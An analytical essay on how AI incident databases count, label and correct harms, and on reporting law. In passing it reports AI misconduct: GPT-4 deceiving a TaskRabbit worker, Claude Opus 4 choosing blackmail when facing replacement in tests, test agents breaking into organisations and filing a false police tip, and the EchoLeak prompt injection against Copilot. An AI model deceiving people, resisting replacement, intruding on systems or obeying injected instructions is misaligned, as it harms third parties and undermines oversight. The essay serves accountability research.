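- A *variant* repeats a known incident, with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system. Editors can list it under the original even if nobody has reported it elsewhere.

In 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, so a writer who mistook reports for incidents would have overstated the number of incidents about fourfold.

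The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. A news service called Event Registry sorts about 150,000 articles a day into clusters about the same event. Language models discard the clusters that seem unrelated to AI harm and label the rest as incidents or hazards. They then label each article, and the event takes the majority label. If two of three articles seem to describe only a possible danger, the event counts as a hazard, even if the third has good evidence of actual harm. The OECD does not verify the articles and warns that entries may contain errors and omissions.

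Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate database entry. The first official correction to the story of the driverless Tesla near Houston took six months. A correction that late would probably produce a second entry and leave the first unchanged.

The OECD's *AIM* lists some hazards that few readers would expect to find in a count of AI dangers. On 10 November 2026 its page listed two new ones: Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts, and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. Both arguably fit the OECD's definition, since either could plausibly lead to harm. An entry from the day before contradicts itself. Its summary describes AI-assisted attacks in India "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the explanation beneath it justifies the hazard label on the grounds that no harm has occurred.

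People also curate the third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) credits it with capturing harms that technical schemes often miss, such as those to people who never used the system.

All the incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker come from the AI Incident Database. The tracker runs the database's reports through a language model, which labels each incident by type of risk, cause and severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the tracker as a proof of concept. Charts from the tracker and the database are therefore based on the same reports, although they can easily be mistaken for independent sources.

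| Collection | Who selects and labels events | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers and human editors | At least 1,600 incidents; the newest entry in mid-November was number 1828 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November |
| AIAAIC | Human curators | More than 2,000 incidents |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model, using the first collection | 1,600 incidents |

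The OECD's documentation gives two figures for how many entries its monitor adds a day, about 10 and about 30. The higher one seems right, because the monitor added some 34 entries a day in the eight weeks after mid-September, when the OECD showed a total of about 17,048.

### The entry on the TaskRabbit test

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 498* covers the test in which GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it had poor eyesight. In the title, GPT-4 poses as a "blind person". The description uses "visually impaired", which is closer to the excuse GPT-4 gave. Neither makes clear that the test was staged and that humans gave GPT-4 a great deal of help.

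The entry lists "OpenAI and GPT-4 researchers" as the alleged deployers. It doesn't name the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, and nobody had yet deployed GPT-4 in the ordinary sense. The alleged victims are the worker and OpenAI. GPT-4 did deceive the worker, but it is hard to see how the episode harmed OpenAI, and the entry gives no explanation. The entry dates the incident to 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released the model. The test took place before the release, so this must be the date of the news coverage.

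The entry also has labels from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, marked as machine-made. They classify the incident as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", within the broader category of malicious actors and misuse, and list AI as the main cause and the intent as intentional. No malicious person was involved, and the tracker's categories for misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities would arguably fit better. The timing label, "pre-deployment", is correct. Only 2% of incidents had that label, according to an earlier version of the tracker. It is the clearest sign in the entry that GPT-4 was not yet a product, and it contradicts the line naming the deployers.

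The entry has two reports, an article from The Telegraph and OpenAI's technical report. The testers later published a six-page annotated transcript that would answer most of these questions. Visitors can submit it through the entry's page, but in 2026 the entry still did not include it.

### How reliable are the labels?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges that the initiative has spot-checked the labels in its AI Incident Tracker but has not completed a systematic validation. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two experts independently labelled ten incidents and then settled their differences. The researchers compared the labels from eight language models with those the experts agreed on.

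The experts often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the level of risk. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on every kind of label.

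That is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts set a low bar on severity and the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them. They plan a larger study that will include a test on incidents not used to improve the instructions. Until then, readers can learn very little from a chart showing a 10% rise in severe incidents, since two people reading the same reports may not agree on which incidents are severe.

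The pilot tested how consistently people and models read the same articles, not whether the articles were right, because the experts could use only the reports in the database. A model could label Incident 498 exactly as an expert would and still miss everything in the transcript. No published study seems to have checked a random sample of entries against original documents, so nobody knows how many are wrong.

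### What the editors found

Editors of the AI Incident Database have described many of its weaknesses. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed the database's roughly 750 incidents for cases where the editing rules were hard to apply. Because they selected hard cases, their study identifies kinds of difficulty but doesn't measure how common each one is.

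Some events have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the decisions. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because the accusations brought severe financial burdens and many children went into foster care. The database treats the scandal as one incident, but counting each family separately would also be defensible and would make a graph of incidents per year look very different.

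A widely used product can also fail many people in much the same way. For example, a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely makes things up. The editors proposed variants partly for this reason.

It can also be uncertain whether an incident caused harm. One entry concerns a claim that YouTube's recommendations showed more election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result. This may have damaged public debate, but nobody can show how the videos affected any particular viewer. The editors include such cases but concede that they are among the hardest to compare with others.

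The cause of an incident is often the least certain part of its record. Editors work mainly from public sources, which rarely describe how a system was set up. Paeth and colleagues distinguish between facts that exist but are unavailable to editors and facts that nobody can recover, for example because a company kept no logs. To say that an AI system caused a harm is also to claim that the harm would not have happened without it, and often no record can prove that. A law requiring companies to report incidents would therefore fill only some of the gaps.

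The best way for AI incident databases to address inaccuracy is to record uncertainty. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures labelling scheme, the person assigning a cause marks it as "known" or "potential", quotes the passage that supports it and explains the choice. Another scheme, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, separates harm that someone could observe from harm that is harder to establish. Detailed instructions helped people applying the CSET scheme agree more often, but some disagreement remained.

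These remedies cover only part of the collection. In 2024, 188 of the more than 750 incidents had labels from the first scheme, and 214 had labels from the second. Incident 498 has neither, so its page doesn't distinguish what the testers documented from what an editor or a model inferred.

### Why counts are not rates

Mengesha and colleagues describe a six-stage funnel from harm to database entry. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise AI's part in it, and a record must survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

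Some harms are far more likely than others to be recorded in the databases. If an American chatbot produces something shocking, the exchange may go viral and the company may issue a statement, so an entry is likely. An entry is much less likely for a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, if nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

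If AI systems cause 1,000 harms every year and the share that reaches a database rises from 2% to 5%, entries rise from 20 to 50. That is an increase of 150%, even though the number of harms hasn't changed. Small changes at each stage can produce such a jump. If the share of harms that gets through each of the six stages rises from 50% to 60%, the share that becomes entries rises from 1.6% to 4.7%.

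The number of entries can also fall while harms increase. If harms double from 1,000 to 2,000 while journalists lose interest and the share recorded falls from 5% to 2%, entries drop from 50 to 40. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that entries about AI-generated misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025. That could mean that these harms became less common or that journalists covered them less.

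Editors' choices also affect the totals. The AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026, and 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of faked election videos led him to search the local press and work backwards. The new entries record cases that the international press mostly ignored, but they don't show that Kosovo has an unusual amount of AI harm. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

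Even a complete count of harms would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because people also use it more. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the two for conversations in which Americans discuss suicide or self-harm with a chatbot:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Distinct individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
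| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

The almost tenfold increase in the first row does not show that chatbots became that much more dangerous, because most of the 77 entries were duplicates or articles about a general pattern. According to the last two rows, the number of bad responses grew while any one conversation became safer, which a count of entries could not show.

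The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to every company's chatbots, and they take the rate of bad responses from tests on especially difficult conversations, so the totals in millions may be much too high. The researchers' model gives only a 59% chance that more people were exposed while the harm per conversation fell. The estimates are still more informative than the figure of 77, because readers can see which assumptions to dispute.

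The same study shows that database entries can represent very different amounts of harm. A language model estimated that the AI Incident Database's 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Two broad entries accounted for nearly all of these, while six of the others each described one person.

### How the numbers appear in public

Booth's TIME article shows that a news story can use incident counts fairly. Booth writes that reports of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. The article also quotes Atherton's caution that part of the rise reflects closer media attention, and it notes that journalists cover only a fraction of real incidents.

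Summaries of incident data can draw conclusions that the data don't support. A slide from the MIT AI Risk Repository includes the claim "Related incidents are growing rapidly" beside a note that most harm from AI goes unreported. The note is true, but it undermines the claim, because if most harm is unreported, a change in the share that is reported could account for all of the growth.

The OECD's front page has the reverse problem, because it reassures readers that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". That comparison corrects for growth in AI coverage but not in AI use. If newspapers print twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices, incidents fall as a share of AI news even if there are just as many of them.

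### What researchers have done with the data

Several studies in 2026 combined the databases, and their results depend on how they cleaned the data. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) removed hazards, events without harm and duplicates from three collections, which left 9,001 incidents. The OECD's monitor, one of the three, had about 17,000 entries at the time, but only 6,129 of the remaining incidents were found there and in neither of the other two. The study used a language model instructed to keep records separate when in doubt, so some duplicates probably remain.

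They also worked out from the articles who had provided and used each system, rather than relying on the databases' lists of deployers. In one case, the AI Incident Database had listed hackers as deployers of a Meta system that they had exploited. Counting incidents by company therefore requires checking the listed deployers, since some may be attackers.

The study then compared 1,901 of the incidents with the risks that companies had described to American investors. In half of them, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The same gap appears within individual companies, including Alphabet and Microsoft, so it is not just a result of which companies attract coverage. The overall figure of one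 half is less reliable, because five companies account for 76% of the incidents, and OpenAI, which has more incidents than almost any of them, is missing because it does not make these filings.

Popchanovska and colleagues used 9,705 entries to study how organisations respond to incidents. They used one article for each entry, and an article written in the first week can't include a fine imposed a year later. The study records what the press reported, including promises, but doesn't check whether anyone kept them. It can show that lawsuits and denials are common in the coverage, but not what most organisations eventually did.

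For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched 183,420 transcripts that people had shared on the social network X. They avoided news reports, which they consider too slow and too unlikely to cover a technical mishap in which nobody died. They identified 698 incidents related to scheming, which means an AI system secretly pursuing goals its makers or users don't want. In many of these incidents, the system did something milder, such as openly disregarding an instruction.

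A transcript is much more direct evidence of an incident than a newspaper article, but most people share transcripts as screenshots, which are easy to fake. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold in six months, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But people were also giving AI agents more work, and without knowing how much more, nobody can tell whether the agents had become more likely to misbehave.

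### What the databases do well

Critics can make most of these objections only because the databases publish so much about themselves, which newspapers seldom do. The AI Incident Database charts how long incidents take to reach the press and which publications its reports come from, and anyone can download the collection. The OECD publishes the reasoning behind each label, so readers can spot the contradiction in the Indian entry.

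An entry also collects its sources, which increasingly include original documents. In mid-November 2026, four of the five recent reports on the AI Incident Database's front page came from organisations involved in the incidents rather than from the press. One was a Japanese city's notice that its self-driving bus had hit a stone wall. In another, Epoch AI reported that a testing firm's agents had tried to exploit its website. Epoch AI did not name the models because it had not verified which ones they were.

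The editors also use titles to indicate how certain they are. Most titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly", but the editors drop these words when the evidence is firm. "Zoox Robotaxi Crossed Into Opposing Lane" has no such qualifier, and neither do several titles about lawyers whom courts had punished for citing invented cases. Atherton notes that the editors may revise titles as they review older records, and each entry has a public history.

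Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases' totals as a minimum, reasoning that the true amount of harm can't be lower than what people have already recorded. They think this works for most kinds of harm, even if some incidents appear twice, because so much goes unreported. This is the safest use of the totals, but someone still has to read the entries first. Otherwise, three cases of self-harm can be counted as a minimum of 77.

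## What reporting practices would keep the record accurate?

Editors of incident databases can correct only some of the errors in the record, because they work from accounts that other people wrote. Companies hold most of the original documents, reporters decide what most people read, and governments can order a company to disclose what it would prefer to keep private. Each group could make the record more accurate with modest effort and expense, although few of the remedies have good evidence behind them.

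### Companies and testers

A company that announces a striking test result can also state the setting, any human help, the prompt and the number of runs. For the blackmail study, one sentence could cover most of this, and a reporter who copied only that sentence would still get the story roughly right: in a fictional company where testers had closed off the alternatives, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, and in no runs without a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals.

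Reports should state the number of runs even when nothing goes wrong. If a model misbehaves in 3% of runs, a tester who tries 100 still has about a 5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). "It never did this in our tests" means little unless readers know how many times the testers tried. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also recommends reporting the details an outsider would need to reconstruct an event, such as the exact model version and the tools it could use.

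Medicine has tried reporting checklists for decades, with mixed results. A 2012 review led by Lucy Turner found that journals endorsing CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials, tended to publish more complete reports, but this may be because careful journals are more likely to endorse it. Sally Hopewell and colleagues then tested an online version in a randomised trial, published in 2016, and found no important improvement in completeness. A checklist probably works best when somebody can refuse to publish an incomplete report, which is rarely the case for a company's blog.

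Publishing a prompt can spoil the test if later models train on it, and a prompt for a hacking exercise could help attackers. A company can instead show the prompt to outside reviewers and publish it once the test is retired. OpenAI could at least have disclosed whether it had changed the standard prompts in the test behind the Hugging Face attack.

Dating every change takes even less effort. In its changelog, Anthropic specified which claim in its risk report had been too broad. OpenAI changed its launch figures for GPT-6 Astra without publishing a changelog.

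### Newsrooms

Reading the original document is often less work than it sounds. ARC's transcript of the TaskRabbit test is six pages long, and the dispute over the drone in Libya concerns two sentences. The analysis of the Hugging Face attack is 91 pages long, but an hour is still enough for a reporter to find the passage that supports the headline.

Headlines deserve the most care. In experiments that Ullrich Ecker and colleagues published in 2014, slightly misleading headlines changed what people remembered and inferred from articles, even when the articles themselves were accurate. Adding "in a test" to headlines about Claude's blackmail would have prevented much of the confusion. That phrase isn't enough when a test affects outside systems, as it did when Claude broke into three organisations. The slightly longer "real systems, during a test" would keep readers from mistaking the test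 for ordinary use or assuming that no real systems were affected.

An outlet should also correct every version it controls, including social media posts, syndicated copies and translations. The experiment with the Canadian broadcaster suggested that an outlet's own retraction works better than doubts raised by outsiders.

No published trial seems to have tested these steps on AI news. The closest, the trial of more careful press releases about health, had a weak result. A newspaper could cheaply run a better test by showing readers the same AI story under one of two headlines and asking them a day later what happened in the story.

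### Databases and a model record

Mengesha and colleagues propose grading the evidence for an estimate of harm. Direct measurements from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings, get the best grade, followed by estimates that combine several partial sources, and then experts' judgement of a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the researchers give no estimate. A conclusion that depends on two estimates gets the grade of the weaker one.

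Editors could grade individual claims in much the same way, ranking a transcript or an independent investigation highest and a story nobody has traced to its source lowest. They should also be free to write "unknown", since an editor or a language model that has to fill every field will sometimes guess.

Entries that describe safety tests need their own label. Mengesha and colleagues matched 12 entries for 2025 to harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm. Three of these described safety tests, and three were composites, such as an entry based on a professional body's warning, so counting each entry as one victim would have been wrong for half of them.

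Linking a correction to the original claim helps only if people see the link. Medical indexes mark retracted papers, but Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider found in 2021 that only about 5% of citations made after a biomedical paper's retraction acknowledged it. A database should put the correction at the top of the old entry and ideally notify people who have downloaded that entry.

Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police shows what a good record could look like. The revision history below is an illustration of what an editor might have logged:

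| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved killing through a police website |
| Setting | Anthropic's automated test on live websites, not a deployment |
| Human role | Staff set up the test and let the model submit forms; no sign that anyone told it to invent a tip |
| Harm | None known; a spam filter caught the tip before investigators saw it |
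| Sources | Anthropic's report of 9 October; the police department's statement |
| Confidence | High on the submission and the lack of harm, which the police confirmed; moderate on the human role, which rests on Anthropic's account |
| Revision history | 9 October: entry created. 12 October: police statement added. 19 October: claim of an "emergency response" checked against the police statement and rejected |

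Grading each claim separately makes the record easier to correct. If Anthropic's logs later showed that a person had suggested the tip, the editor could change the claim about the human role without casting doubt on the one about the spam filter. The record also keeps the rejected claim, so the next writer who finds the "emergency response" can see why it is wrong.

If a full record took an hour to write, the AI Incident Database could probably write one for every new incident, because it added fewer than two a day from May to July 2026. The OECD's monitor adds about 34 a day, which would occupy four people full-time, seven days a week. It could reserve full records for the entries that officials and journalists cite most.

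### What aviation does differently

American aviation has separate agencies for learning from mistakes and punishing them. A pilot who drifts off the assigned altitude can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of pilots and airlines. NASA removes the names from each report and publishes lessons from the collection. With some exceptions, such as crimes and accidents, the FAA can't use a report to punish whoever filed it.

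NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026). Pilots can safely admit their own errors to NASA, which has no airline policy to defend. Many of the reports concern near misses, which are far more common than accidents and from which people can learn the same lessons. Wei and Heim cite a medical estimate of up to 300 near misses for every event that causes harm.

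The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transportation accidents. Because it has no power to punish, companies have less reason to fight it, and they can help gather the facts. Its investigators can also use data from recorders, so they don't need to rely on what a company or a witness remembers. Such data improved the record of the Tesla crash near Houston.

Copying the aviation system elsewhere has proved difficult. NASA also runs a confidential reporting scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be keener to join one. These companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions also help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, and AI companies' staff have almost none.

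Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation, because thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, while only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models. Leaving OpenAI's name out of a report that hundreds of agents had attacked a site for sharing AI models would not have hidden the company's identity for long. Confidential reporting may suit individual employees and smaller firms that use AI better than the leading developers.

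### Combining three kinds of report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Georgetown centre CSET, proposes a system with three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain serious incidents and could report others voluntarily, while members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could report harm they had seen or suffered. Every agency would collect the same minimum set of facts so that the results could be combined, and an independent board would investigate the most important cases.

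Dixon and Frase's most striking evidence comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state in about the same period. The gap is real, but these counts exaggerate it because the voluntary system asked only for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. They also report that new protocols based on the mandatory reports helped cut operations on the wrong patient or body part from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but with numbers this small, the fall could easily be due to chance.

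They make a similar comparison for cars. Between 2016 and 2021, NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. After reporting became mandatory, it recorded 522 in under two years. Mandatory reporting surely helped, but it may not account for the whole twelvefold increase, because the first figure counts investigations, the second counts reports, and more cars had the technology by then.

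A 2023 study of data breaches by Aniket Kesari, which Wei and Heim recount, gives better evidence that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. It found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. The wording of the laws made a large difference. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had about 13% fewer complaints about breaches.

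Voluntary reporting can also work well. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten smaller reporting systems add to the main one, and air traffic staff alone supply 7% of the reports and extra details for another 7%. This supports the CSET proposal's central idea that different people see different parts of an event. Unlike a pilot who hits a goose, however, a company whose agent has hacked another firm has something to hide.

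### What the law requires now

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require reports of AI incidents, but these laws cover few events and make very little information public.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office. Under a July 2026 amendment, reports about products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model also go to the Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment also postponed the high-risk obligations by 12 or 16 months, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so providers of high-risk systems are unlikely to file many reports before December 2027.

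California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must report "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury;
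- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last item doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion is sensible because otherwise a company that staged a scenario to provoke deception would have to report the result as an incident.

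New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York opened its registration portal on 10 November for large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

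| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Urgent cases | 10 days after a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | Nothing on request; an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Nothing on request; an anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

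The European deadlines in the table come from a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company. In California, officials can pass individual reports to legislators and the governor, though CalMatters (2025) notes that trade secrets may be removed first. In a year with one or two incidents, an anonymised summary may have to leave out nearly everything of interest to avoid identifying the company.

The thresholds exclude most of the incidents that people have argued about in 2026. The false tip falls below them because it hurt nobody. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California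 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The forms also collect little detail. Both states ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the company was using the model internally. They don't ask who directed the system, what its prompt was or how certain the company is. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, so a mistaken first account could stay on file. The model record above would fit on one page, and either state could adopt its fields without changing who has to report.

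More states may follow. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But in September, Stan reported that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### Keeping the logs

None of these reports will be accurate if the evidence has been lost. Dixon and Frase suggest an AI equivalent of the flight recorder, and Ezell and colleagues describe what it would record for agents. It would log all of the model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning, the web pages it read and the commands it sent to other software. The developer would also record each change to the model or the code around it.

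In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, but the public notices described only what could happen, not why the assistant followed the instructions. Ezell and colleagues point out that it might have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway, and that the two faults would need different repairs. An investigator with the logs would have a much better chance of working out which one occurred.

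An incident report would include redacted logs, and the developer would keep the full logs for investigators. Redaction protects users' private messages, but someone has to pay for storing the full logs and decide how long to keep them. In 2025 Anthropic deleted customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, kept those that broke its rules for up to two years, and let some approved customers have nothing stored.

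Thirty days would often be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip, and it found one of Claude's break-ins more than half a year after it happened. It still had the logs because both happened in its own tests. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, the logs might have been deleted before anyone looked. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as handling money, which seems a fair compromise.

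Even a complete log is better evidence of which commands an agent ran than of why it ran them, so any motive stated in a record should have its own confidence grade.

### Liability, secrecy and delay

Companies have a serious reason not to write down how their products hurt people. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) observes that a careful account would help the victim's lawyer. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies would contribute to a shared collection, but after eight years few do. In a survey of healthcare workers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits.

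McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That might well make products safer, but the public would get no account of the incidents. The NTSB offers a better model. American law keeps the agency's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages but allows the facts its staff gather to be used in court. A similar rule for AI would let investigators speak freely without hiding evidence from victims. It should not protect false reports, or a company like Cruise could use it to protect itself.

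Trade secrets justify some redactions, as long as readers are told about them. SB 53 requires developers who redact the safety documents it makes them publish to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years. Applying that rule to incident reports would at least show readers where the gaps are, and it would preserve the original in case the redaction turned out to hide a mistake, as NHTSA's refusal to release the Autosteer data did.

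Security is a stronger reason to delay publication than to keep details secret permanently. Publishing details of an unrepaired flaw could lead to more attacks, so the details can wait until it is repaired. Security specialists already share information about flaws this way, and McGregor thinks governments should begin with AI security incidents because companies will resist less. A bill introduced in Congress in June, H.R. 9333, would define the main kinds of AI incident and lay the groundwork for voluntary federal reporting. Beginning with security is practical, but a system limited to security incidents would miss the false police tip and the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship, since neither involved a break-in.

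Verification is slow whatever the rules. The NTSB took 22 months to publish its final report on the crash near Houston, and few newspapers or legislators will wait that long. Wei and Heim suggest reporting in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery and the investigation's results later. This works only if the early notice says what isn't yet known. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew a claim about Claude's beliefs that it could have avoided making in July by writing "not yet known" instead.
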